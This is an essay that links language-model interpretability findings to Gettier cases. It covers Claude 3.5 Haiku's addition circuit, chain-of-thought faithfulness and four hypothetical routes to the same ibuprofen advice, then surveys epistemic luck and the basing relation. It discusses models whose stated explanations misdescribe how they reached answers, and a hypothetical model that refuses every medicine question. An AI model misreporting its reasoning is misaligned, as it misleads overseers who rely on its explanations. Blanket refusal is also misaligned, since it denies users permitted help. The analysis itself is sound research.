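# Right answers reached by deviant routes and Gettier-style luck in model reasoning

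## A correct answer, a sound reason and a different cause

A language model is a computer program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a vast body of text instead of writing its methods by hand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learns its own strategies during training, and these are spread over the billions of computations behind each word, where even the developers cannot simply read them off. People who ask a model a question often want a reason along with the answer. The answer can be correct and the reason sound even when something else in the model produced the answer, such as recall of an exam question from the training text or a crude rule that reacts to a single word. A related problem arises for human belief in what philosophers call Gettier cases, where someone has good grounds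 for a belief that is true only by accident. Most philosophers decline to call such a belief knowledge.

### How one model added 36 and 59

The clearest example on record is an addition problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They first trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made up of "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. They then graphed which features drove which others on the way to an output. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they also tested it on the original model by suppressing or swapping groups of features and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

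Two paths led to the sum. One dealt in rough size: features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that one fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only in last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give a sum that ends in 5. Together they leave 95. The neighbouring numbers that end in 5 are 85 and 105, seven and thirteen away from the estimate. In general, an exact last digit and an estimate that misses by less than five fix a sum completely, since numbers with the same last digit lie ten apart. (That is the idealised version. In the model, features make some outputs more likely than others, and nothing need correspond to a final act of comparison.)

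The researchers then asked the model the same sum in conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this answer too and found the same set of features behind it, so the model had not switched to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, since the model has memorised the single-digit addition table and did use the entry for 6 and 9. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes such explanations as "lossy, not false" and treats the lookup table as the missing part here. That seems to be the wrong omission, because anyone who adds by carrying also recalls 6 plus 9 from memory. The reply leaves out the estimate near 92, which was half of the computation, and adds a carry that does not appear in the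 graph.

The graph captures only part of the computation, so any conclusion about the carry is tentative. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, the circuits for single digit positions worked largely independently of one another, while a separate mechanism probably handled the carries. Digit-by-digit processing is therefore not unique to Haiku, and a model could have a mechanism that functions as a carry outside the circuits that handle the digits. Even so, none of the evidence on Haiku supports the sequence of steps in its explanation.

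The model's actual method of adding was sound. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, for instance in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of the volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A list of memorized sums would not behave like this. The model had learned a way of adding that carried over to new settings, and its explanation described a different method that also works.

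One such case shows that a model can give a right answer and a sound explanation while reaching the answer by a different route from the one it explains, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs from a biased sample.

### Stated reasons, routes and chains of thought

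A model's *stated reason* is the consideration it gives for its answer. Its *route* is the internal process that actually produced the answer. A route is *deviant* if it yields a correct answer but does not depend on the stated reason in the way the model's words imply. Calling a route deviant is not a judgment of its quality, since Haiku's route to 95 was both deviant and reliable.

A model can state its reason before or after it answers. Haiku explained its sum afterwards, so the words about carrying cannot have helped produce the 95. Current models write much of their text before the final answer, in a *chain of thought*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, finds a third side of 13 and adds the three lengths to get 30. Since a model reads its own earlier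 words as it writes, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, and answers often improve when a model writes one. But not every step in it necessarily contributes to the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation, whether given before or after the answer, reflects the route the model took to that answer.

Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and estimated that 217 of them base a central claim on this interpretation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers.

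Two kinds of deviant route come up again and again. The first is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but is not what makes it right. Longer school essays tend to be better ones, so a program that counted words would often agree with the teacher's marks, and a pupil could beat it by padding. The other is a *memorised answer*, which the model recalls from its training data instead of working it out from the question. (Some authors call both of them shortcuts.)

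A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model remembered it or worked it out. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might reply "Austin" because it saw the same sentence in training, or because it inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step process in Haiku, and when they swapped its Texas features for California ones, the output changed to Sacramento. They also found a more direct association alongside the two steps, so a model can both remember and reason on the same question, and both can make the same answer more likely.

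### One reply, four routes

The sum is a limited example because the model's actual method was about as good as the one it described. A hypothetical medical case shows what can happen when the actual method is worse. A user gives a model the record of a patient who has had a bleeding ulcer and asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for this patient. The model replies, "No. The patient has had a bleeding ulcer, and ibuprofen would raise the risk of another bleed."

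That advice is sensible, and so is the reason given for it. According to the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the chance of stomach bleeding is higher in people who "have had stomach ulcers or bleeding problems". *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, from Britain's NHS, lists a past or present ulcer among the things that may make the drug unsuitable. Doctors do sometimes prescribe drugs from ibuprofen's family to such patients. *Proton Pump Inhibitors (PPIs)*, a review of medicines that reduce stomach acid, cites an international consensus that people who have bled from an ulcer and still need a drug from this family should preferably take a COX-2 selective one, which is easier on the stomach, together with an acid reducer. Plain ibuprofen is not COX-2 selective and does not contain an acid reducer. "No" is therefore the right default for this patient, but not an absolute rule.

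Now let four versions of the model give this reply, word for word.

In the REASONING version, the model registers the past ulcer bleed, which raises its estimate of the risk, and that higher estimate leads it to answer "no".

The FIXED-ANSWER version answers "no" to every question about whether a medicine is suitable. It then searches the record for something that would justify that answer, and in this case it finds the ulcer.

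The KEYWORD version answers "no" whenever the word "ulcer" appears in the record, including in the phrase "no history of ulcer". It too writes its explanation to fit the answer.

In the MEMORISED version, the training text contained an exam item with nearly the same wording and the answer "no". The model recalls that answer and adds the explanation afterwards. Whoever wrote the exam item presumably had the bleeding risk in mind, but the model did not reach its answer by considering that risk.

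The versions give different answers once the record changes. A patient whose record reads "no history of ulcer" and contains no reason to avoid the drug can normally take ibuprofen. If another patient has never had an ulcer but takes a blood thinner, "no" is again the right default, because the American label also lists blood thinners as raising the chance of bleeding.

| Version | What produces the "no" | "No history of ulcer", no other risk | Blood thinner, no mention of an ulcer |
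|---|---|---|---|
| REASONING | The bearing of the history on bleeding risk | Yes (right) | No (right) |
| FIXED-ANSWER | A standing tendency to refuse | No (wrong) | No (right) |
| KEYWORD | The word "ulcer" | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| MEMORISED | A recalled exam item | Depends on whether the wording still triggers the recall | Depends on the same thing |

The table assumes that the REASONING version also has information about blood thinners, and that the KEYWORD version answers "yes" when its keyword is absent. Real models seldom fit one version exactly, but the four versions are reference points for comparing messier cases.

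Lindsey and colleagues tested a case close to the REASONING version. They described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162 over 98 and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances, then explained that the findings suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the answer, although the prompt did not contain the word, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure activated them most strongly. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. The pre-eclampsia diagnosis therefore helped to produce the original answer, which shows that a reason a model states after its answer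 can still be one of the answer's causes.

Another of their medical cases is hard to classify. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain and gave many good reasons. The question is an excellent one because it helps to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The swelling and breathlessness fed into the model's features for heart failure, but its features for acute coronary syndrome got only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell from the graph, or from the model's answer and reasons, whether it was weighing the two diagnoses against each other at all.

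### Three separate questions

For any such reply, we can ask whether the answer is right, whether the stated reason is sound, and whether that reason produced the answer. A reason is sound here if it is true and supports the answer. All four ibuprofen versions have the same wording, so in each the answer is right and the stated reason is sound. They differ only in whether that reason produced the answer.

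The third question does not always have a clear answer. In the FIXED-ANSWER version, the ulcer is an *unused reason*, one that made no difference to the answer, since the model would still refuse if the ulcer were removed from the record. The KEYWORD version is harder to settle. The word "ulcer" is in the record because the patient had one, so the ulcer helped cause the "no", but not through any risk it posed. Whether that kind of cause is enough for the answer to rest on the reason is a question about what philosophers call basing, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. For Haiku's sum, the answer to the third question is "partly", because the table entry for 6 and 9 figured in both the explanation and the route.

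An unsound method can also produce a right answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes has used a worthless method, but a description of it would be a faithful explanation of how the pupil got the answer. Barez and colleagues include soundness among their four criteria for a faithful explanation, but add that it is not a strict requirement because a model can reason badly. It seems better to leave soundness out of faithfulness altogether, since otherwise an accurate report of bad reasoning would count as unfaithful.

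Visibly flawed reasoning can also precede a correct answer that it did not produce. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Someone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the 13 must have come from computation that the model did not write down. As in the last three ibuprofen versions, the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. A careful reader can detect this from the text alone by noticing that 16 has become 13, but can't do the same with the ibuprofen reply because everything in it is true.

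## Gettier cases and what makes a true belief lucky

Philosophers have studied accidental truth mainly in human beliefs, and most of the modern work replies to a three-page paper from 1963. The paper argued against the view that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. It is unclear how many philosophers held this view. According to *Epistemic Luck*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) did before 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last revised January 2026) calls that history "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the people who stated the view were mainly its critics.

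The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Suppose a card player believes, on no evidence, that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts, and it is. He is right against odds of 31 to 1, but he doesn't know what the card is until the dealer turns it over and he sees it. Seeing it doesn't guarantee that he is right, since he could in principle be hallucinating, but few philosophers require a guarantee. If knowledge required evidence that entails what we believe, we would know next to nothing about the world around us. But evidence that falls short of a guarantee sometimes supports a falsehood, so a justified belief can still be true by luck.

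### Where luck enters in three famous cases

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that someone who is justified in a belief is also justified in whatever he correctly deduces from it and accepts for that reason. He then described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Jones has had a Ford for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and forms the statement "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". An either-or statement is true if at least one half of it is true, so this one follows from the claim about the Ford. Smith sees that it follows and accepts it. Jones does not own a Ford, and the car he is driving is a rental, but the statement is still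 true because Brown is, by coincidence, in Barcelona.

Smith's belief is therefore true, and on Gettier's two assumptions it is justified. Yet he clearly doesn't know it. All his evidence is about Jones's car, but the belief is true because of where Brown happens to be. Unrelated good luck made his conclusion true despite the bad luck that made his premise false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early twentieth-century example from Bertrand Russell in which luck enters at a different point. You look at a clock that you believe is going. It has stopped, but you look at a moment when it shows the right time. Russell was discussing the nature of belief and drew no conclusion about justification. In this case the evidence at least concerns the right subject, since a clock face is evidence about the time, but the hands no longer move with the time. A clock that stopped at two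 is right for only two of the day's 1,440 minutes, and your belief is true because you happened to look during one of them.

In the barn case, which Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry is driving through a county where the locals have put up façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has no reason to suspect this. He looks at one structure, believes that it is a barn, and happens to have picked the only real one in the county. Here even the instrument, Henry's eyesight, works properly, and the barn itself causes his belief. The luck comes entirely from his surroundings, because almost anything else he might have looked at would have fooled him. Most philosophers say that Henry does not know there is a barn there, though they agree less about this case than about Smith's.

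### Harmless luck and veritic luck

Everything anyone knows depends on some kind of luck, so if all luck destroyed knowledge, no one would know anything. Peter Unger pointed this out in 1968 and described three kinds of luck that are compatible with knowledge. A witness to a freak accident knows that it happened, although the accident was a fluke. The only survivor of a plane crash knows that she survived, although she is lucky to be alive. And someone whose brain a bullet narrowly missed can find out that he was shot, although he may be lucky that he can still think.

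In 1992, Mylan Engel distinguished two kinds of luck in true belief. *Evidential luck* is luck in getting one's evidence. For example, a robber's mask slips for a moment during a bank robbery, and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She was lucky to get that glimpse, but given the glimpse, it is no accident that she is right, and she knows who robbed the bank. With *veritic luck*, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true given the evidence the person has. In Engel's view, only veritic luck rules out knowledge, and all genuine Gettier cases involve it.

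Duncan Pritchard kept the term but redefined it. On his definition, a true belief is veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A nearby possible world is a way things could have been that differs only slightly from how they are. Pritchard holds the person's method fixed, rather than their evidence as Engel does. Both definitions count the stopped-clock belief as lucky, because the clock would have shown two whatever the time was, and in most nearby worlds you would have looked at it at a different time.

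Some philosophers deny that luck in one's evidence is always harmless. Gilbert Harman imagined a woman, Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. The leader's associates have meanwhile gone on television to deny it, and everyone else has seen the broadcast. Jill would usually have turned the television on too, and then she would not have known what to believe. Harman concluded that she does not know the leader was assassinated. Hamid Vahid agreed, arguing that a belief falls short of knowledge if the person could easily have been unjustified in holding it. But *Epistemic Luck* points out that Vahid's principle would also deny knowledge to the bank teller, who could just as easily have been looking down into her cash drawer. That seems a good reason to side with Engel. How close someone came to having worse evidence doesn't settle whether her actual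 evidence made her right by accident.

### False premises and missing causes

An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that S's justification for P does not rest on any false belief. This excludes Smith, who reasoned from a false belief about a Ford. It also excludes the person with the stopped clock, if we count "this clock is working" among the beliefs that person relies on.

As it stands, the condition is too strict. If Smith is having coffee with Brown in Barcelona and still believes that Jones owns a Ford, he has two grounds for the either-or statement. One is false, but the other justifies his belief by itself, so he surely knows the statement is true. The condition must therefore require only that the justification not *essentially* depend on a falsehood.

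In that form it is too weak. Brian Skyrms described a man who knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit when struck, and that he is holding one. He concludes that it will light. But this match is the first defective one ever made, and friction can't ignite it. A burst of radiation happens to set it off just as he strikes it. Everything he reasoned from was true, and he was still right by luck. Henry is another counterexample, since he arguably sees the barn without inferring anything.

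Warfield (2005) and Peter Klein (2008) argued that the condition is too strict, because a person can gain knowledge from a false premise. In Klein's example, a professor remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. He does have one, and the secretary did tell him, but on Thursday. The professor has forgotten that he was on campus on Thursday, so if he didn't think it was Friday, he wouldn't believe that he had been told. His belief about the appointment depends on the false belief, yet he seems to know about the appointment. Klein argues that the falsehood is close enough to the truth. "My secretary told me on Friday" entails "My secretary told me", which is true and supports the conclusion. The professor's memory also supports this weaker claim.

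*Epistemic Luck* replies that perhaps nobody can believe "he told me on Friday" without also believing "he told me". In that case the professor has a true ground as well as a false one, like Smith in the café. This may be right, but it makes the verdict depend on how we count a person's beliefs, which is hard to check. Klein's explanation has its own gap. Smith's false belief about the Ford also entails a truth that his evidence supports, namely the either-or statement itself, so Klein presumably has to require that the supporting truth not be the conclusion. Still, he seems right about the professor. The day the professor was told made no difference to whether there was an appointment, and a false premise does little harm when the conclusion would be just as well supported without the false part.

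Goldman proposed a different diagnosis in 1967. On his causal theory, S knows that P exactly when an appropriate causal link connects the fact that P to S's belief that P. The appropriate links are perception, memory, chains of causes that the person correctly reconstructs by warranted inferences, and combinations of these. Brown's being in Barcelona did not help cause Smith's belief, so Smith does not know. The same is true in Gettier's other case, where Smith believes that the man who will get a certain job has ten coins in his pocket, because he has counted Jones's coins and heard that Jones will get the job. In fact Smith will get it and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith lacks knowledge because his belief was caused by Jones's coins but is true because of his own.

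The barn case defeats the causal theory because a real barn caused Henry's belief in the ordinary way. The setting doesn't matter much. Koka's *Xuanzang & the Gettier Problem* gives a version in which a traveller in a desert full of mirages happens to look at the one real lake. The theory also depends heavily on the word "appropriate", since a fact can cause a belief by a roundabout path that gives no knowledge.

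### Could the belief easily have been false?

Henry's problem lies in what would have happened if things had gone a little differently, and two later conditions address this. In 1981 Robert Nozick defended *sensitivity*, the condition that S would not believe P if P were false. To test for it, we look at the nearest possible worlds in which P is false and ask whether S still believes it. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, believes there is water at that spot, and on arriving finds water under a rock. If there had been no water, the mirage would have looked the same and he would still have believed there was, so his belief is insensitive and he did not know. The belief based on the stopped clock is also insensitive, since at five past two you would still have read two.

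Saul Kripke showed that sensitivity does not solve the fake-barn case. Suppose nobody could have put up a façade where the real barn stands. Then if the barn had not been there, Henry would have seen an empty field and would not have believed he was seeing a barn. His belief is sensitive, although he is as lucky as before. Or suppose that all the façades are green and all the real barns are red, and Henry has no idea that colour matters. His belief that he sees a *red barn* is sensitive, because without the red barn he would have seen a green façade at most, but his belief that he sees a *barn* is not. It would be odd if he knew there was a red barn in front of him but not that there was a barn.

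Sensitivity also excludes things that people do know. In Jonathan Vogel's example, anyone who follows golf knows that not every player in this year's Masters tournament will hit a hole-in-one at a certain difficult hole in the first round. But if, against astronomical odds, they all were going to do it, we would still believe beforehand that they weren't. Keith DeRose made a related objection. Under the sensitivity condition, a man can know that he has hands, because he would notice if he didn't. But he can't know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon who deceives him into thinking he has hands, because he wouldn't notice if he were. DeRose called this combination "abominable". Nozick and others refined the condition by asking what S would believe *using the same method*, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, DeRose's argument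 should work equally well against the refined versions. Most epistemologists have given up the sensitivity condition.

Ernest Sosa proposed safety as an alternative to sensitivity in 1999. S's belief that P is *safe* if P is true in all nearby worlds where S believes it. Pritchard counts only the worlds in which S forms the belief in the same way, and requires P to be true in nearly all of them. Safety depends only on nearby worlds where S believes P, whereas sensitivity depends on worlds where P is false, however distant they are. If demons pose no real risk, the man's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe although it is insensitive, so the abominable conjunction does not arise. Safety also supports the usual verdict that Henry lacks knowledge, because he could easily have been looking at a façade while believing that he saw a barn.

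It is hard to settle how strict the condition should be. If P must be true in *all* the nearby worlds, then Kripke's coloured barns are a problem again, as Peter Murphy pointed out, because the belief that there is a red barn is safe while the belief that there is a barn is not. If *nearly all* is enough, then a person who correctly believes before the draw that her lottery ticket will lose has a safe belief, but many philosophers deny that she knows it.

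It is also hard to say which possible worlds count as nearby. Juan Comesaña imagined a Halloween party whose host doesn't want a man called Michael to find it. Judy gives every guest the same correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the party will move. One guest almost came in a realistic Michael costume but changed his mind. He follows Judy's directions and seems to know where the party is, yet his belief could easily have been false. A defender of safety can answer that the world where he wears the costume isn't near in the relevant respects, but must then explain which respects are relevant.

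Necessary truths raise a different difficulty. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 97 is prime, and it lands on "prime". The resulting belief is trivially safe, because 97 is prime in every possible world. Sensitivity doesn't help, because it concerns worlds where the belief is false, and there are none. Nozick conceded, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, that his sensitivity condition cannot apply to necessary truths. The natural repair is to assess the method rather than the single belief, and ask whether the same method could easily have led to *some* false belief. The coin could have landed the other way, and it could just as easily give a wrong answer about 91 or 93. This correctly excludes the lucky belief from knowledge, but the result now depends on what counts as the same method.

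### Safe beliefs that are still lucky

The most serious objection is that a belief can be safe for reasons unrelated to the believer's evidence. Jennifer Lackey raised this objection in a 2006 review of Pritchard's book. Her character Janice drives into a farming community where only one barn is real. The residents have a strict policy of putting the real barn at the southernmost end of the field, where traffic enters. Janice once lived on that spot, and out of nostalgia she would look only there. She sees the barn and believes it is a barn. In every nearby world the barn is there and she looks at it, so her belief is safe, but Lackey still regards it as plainly lucky.

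Avram Hiller and Ram Neta reached a similar result in 2007 by changing one half of Gettier's either-or statement. In their version, Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, although Smith has no evidence of that. Brown wins no Grammy in any nearby world, so the belief is safe. But Smith inferred it from the false belief that Jones owns a Ford, and given his evidence he is right by luck. He is lucky by Engel's definition but not by Pritchard's. I think this is the better of the two counterexamples because it relies only on the verdict about Smith, which almost everyone already accepts, and not on a verdict about barns.

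Paulson (2023) argues in *Luck and Reasons* that such cases show that luck depends on the quality of a person's reasons. Seeing something that looks like a barn is a reason to believe that it is one, but only against a background assumption that the surroundings are normal. In Janice's case that assumption is false, even though her nostalgia and the residents' policy make her belief robust. Paulson contrasts her with a driver in an ordinary county that a newspaper has wrongly reported to be full of fake barns. Reading the report would give this driver a reason to doubt her eyes, but she hasn't read it and her surroundings are normal, so she knows there is a barn there.

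Defenders of safety have two ways to answer Lackey. They can accept that Janice knows, since she was never in danger of error. That is not absurd, and Paulson holds that luck in fake-barn cases undermines knowledge only to some degree. Or they can widen the range of cases to include the façades elsewhere in the field, arguing that Janice would judge those the same way if she looked. Her belief is then unsafe, but the test no longer concerns what could *easily* have happened, because Janice would never have looked there. Neither answer resolves the case of Smith and the Grammy.

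### Success through competence

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason why repairs to the justified-true-belief analysis keep failing. If a repair adds a condition that a false belief could also meet, we can build a counterexample by starting with a justified false belief that meets it and changing the story so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary has good eyesight and sees a man in her living room whom she takes for her husband. The man is her husband's brother, who looks very like him, and her husband is elsewhere, so her belief that her husband is in the living room is justified but false. If her husband were also in the room, out of sight, her belief would be true and would still meet every condition it met before, but she wouldn't know that he was there.

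One response to Gettier cases is to require more of justification. In *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, Egré, Marty and Renne (2014) distinguish reasons that support a belief from those that are also *adequate*, and they stipulate that whatever an adequate reason supports is true. Smith's evidence about the Ford supports a falsehood, so it is inadequate. Knowledge can then remain justified true belief, as long as the justification is adequate. This blocks Zagzebski's recipe at its first step, because nobody can have an adequate reason for a false belief. But they deliberately leave adequacy undefined, so the hard part of the problem remains as the question of what makes a reason adequate.

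Sosa instead built the link between skill and truth into the definition of knowledge. He compared a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it hits because of that skill. A skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back is accurate and adroit but not apt. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, and for Sosa knowledge is apt belief. Smith deduces competently, but his conclusion is true because of Brown's coincidental trip, just as the shot hits because of the second gust. The belief about the Grammy is safe but not apt, because no skill of Smith's explains why it is true.

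Henry is much harder to exclude. He can recognise barns, he used that ability, and he was right, apparently because of it. Sosa accepted that Henry knows, but added that he lacks a better state, "reflective knowledge", and that this explains why most people hesitate to say he knows. Others who favour the approach deny that he knows. Some argue that Henry loses his ability to recognise barns when he enters the county, much as a competent swimmer can't swim in a dry pool. Others hold that he keeps the ability but is right more because of luck. Paulson objects to such accounts more generally. He argues that we can't judge whether a belief was true *because of* an ability without first judging how good the person's reasons were, so an appeal to ability can't explain luck without relying on that earlier judgement.

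### The generality problem

The question of whether Henry has his ability "in the county" or "in general" is a case of the generality problem. A theory that judges a belief by the method behind it needs a description of that method, and any method can be described in many ways. The problem first became prominent for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. It applies equally to Pritchard's "same way" and Sosa's "competence".

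The stopped clock shows that a method's reliability can depend heavily on how we describe the method. If we describe yours as reading a wall clock, it is right nearly every time. If we describe it as reading *this* clock today, it is right for two minutes out of 1,440, and if we describe it as reading this clock at two o'clock, it can't go wrong. All three descriptions are accurate. Paulson notes the same pattern with the barns: a glance from the road is good enough for knowledge in rural areas generally, not good enough in the county with the façades, and good enough again if we consider only this one real barn.

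The very narrow descriptions are easy to reject, because they would make every true belief reliable. Choosing among the others takes an argument. One approach is to ask what the believer was relying on. Henry was relying on a general ability to tell barns from other things, and on the assumption that he was in normal surroundings, rather than on any special fact about that barn. This seems a sensible guide, although it brings the person's reasons back into a test that was supposed to do without them. Timothy Williamson, who also accepts that knowledge must be safe, acknowledges the circularity. He writes that in difficult cases we may have to decide whether someone knows before deciding whether the belief was safe.

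A circle of this kind defeats any attempt to define knowledge in simpler terms. It matters less to someone judging whether a particular person was right by luck, provided they specify the belief, the method and the range of nearby cases. The belief has to be specific because "that is a red barn" can be safe when "that is a barn" is not. The description of the method has to fit what the believer relied on. The range might cover the structures along this road, those in the whole county, or every barn Henry will pass in his life.

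## What it takes for an answer to rest on a reason

To describe how someone formed a belief, we have to know which of their reasons they relied on. This isn't always obvious, because people can have a good reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. For example, a juror may remember all the evidence that proves a defendant is guilty, but believe he is guilty only because she is prejudiced against people from his town. She would have believed it even if the evidence had cleared him. Her belief is correct, and she could give excellent reasons for it, but she doesn't hold it for any of those reasons.

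Ye gives a milder example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in the papers and exams for a course, and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief is better than Barry's, even though their evidence is equally good.

*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011) explains the two terms philosophers use for this difference. *Propositional justification* means having good reasons for believing something, and *doxastic justification* means believing it on the basis of those reasons. Barry and the juror have only propositional justification, because their beliefs are not based on their good reasons.

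A belief can also rest on a worthless reason. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has impeccable evidence but ignores it and believes that the defendant is guilty because a coin came up heads. Smith, in Gettier's case, had neither juror's problem, since he had good evidence and believed his either-or statement because of it.

The same question applies to models, whether or not they have beliefs and reasons in the full sense. If a model gives a sound reason for a correct answer, what must be true for the answer to rest on that reason?

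### Causes and the superstitious lawyer

The usual view is that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it. Keith Korcz called this the standard view in his 1997 survey *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, but added that no analysis of basing was generally accepted.

Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether the reason must produce the belief or sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives the example of people who believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. If a reason only has to produce a belief, their belief still rests on whatever they first learned it from. If a reason has to sustain a belief, their belief must rest on something they still have, perhaps a feeling of certainty that has proved reliable in the past.

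Turri argues for the causal view on the ground that reasons make a difference. If we thought that an eyewitness's testimony was a juror's reason, and then learned that it had no effect on whether she believed the defendant guilty or on how firmly, we would conclude that it was not her reason. Something must also explain why a person uses one available reason and not another. Butch, a master butcher, can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye to within a pound. He looks at a slab on a scale, sees that the scale reads 25 pounds, and also sees by his own skill that the slab weighs about 25 pounds. If he forms his belief for only one of these reasons, it can't be a brute fact which one it was. Causation would explain it, since causes also make a difference.

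Keith Lehrer challenged the causal view in 1971 with a story about a lawyer. All the evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth as well. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because of a card reading. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the same thing. He recognises that the argument is good. But the murders were so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards can overcome this wish. So the argument does not cause his belief, but Lehrer thought that it gives him knowledge. If Lehrer is right, a belief can rest on a reason that does not cause it.

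Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say he knows it or is justified in believing it. Turri agrees, but admits he has found no way to argue for this without assuming the conclusion.

The distinction between the two kinds of justification helps explain the lawyer's case. He has an excellent argument, understands it and could present it in court, which may be why some people are inclined to credit him with knowledge. But if the cards had indicated guilt, he would have believed his client was guilty despite having the same argument. He is therefore in much the same position as the prejudiced juror, and few people would say that being able to recite the evidence means she knows the defendant is guilty. A defender of Lehrer could answer that the lawyer has worked through his argument, while the juror may not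 have worked through hers. But that shows only how well he understands the argument, not that he believes the conclusion because of it.

### Accounts that do not require an actual cause

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer's case with a counterfactual account. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it, or if the reason would have caused it had the actual cause been absent and the person still held the belief. Without his faith in the cards, the lawyer could still have believed his client was innocent only if he had lost his strong wish for the client to be guilty. In that case the argument would have convinced him, so on Swain's account his belief rests on the argument.

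Turri objects that something that would have caused an outcome may not have actually contributed to it. In his example, the pitcher Curt Schilling wins a game for the Red Sox while his teammate Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not pitched, but he contributed nothing to the actual victory.

Joseph Tolliver found a case in which Swain's account gets the direction of support wrong. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate the period, the time one full swing takes. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But if she had held both beliefs without the measurement causing her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. So Swain's account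 implies that each belief rests on the other. Swain could perhaps reply that the student would need to make a further inference and that his account should exclude such changes, but he would then need a principled way to decide which changes to allow.

On *doxastic* accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person judges that the reason supports it. This fits the lawyer, who judges that his argument is good. Turri's counterexample is Martin, who believes that there is life elsewhere in the universe. Martin thinks that water beneath the surface of Mars and the abundance of suitable conditions throughout the universe are both good evidence for this. But months of fruitless job-hunting have exhausted him, and only the thought about suitable conditions affects his belief. He judges that he has two good reasons but believes for only one of them, which may be slightly irrational but is surely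 possible.

A person can also judge that one belief supports another only because someone told them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader says. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this. It would be very odd if all his other beliefs now rested on his belief in God. Young children pose the opposite problem for doxastic accounts, because they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

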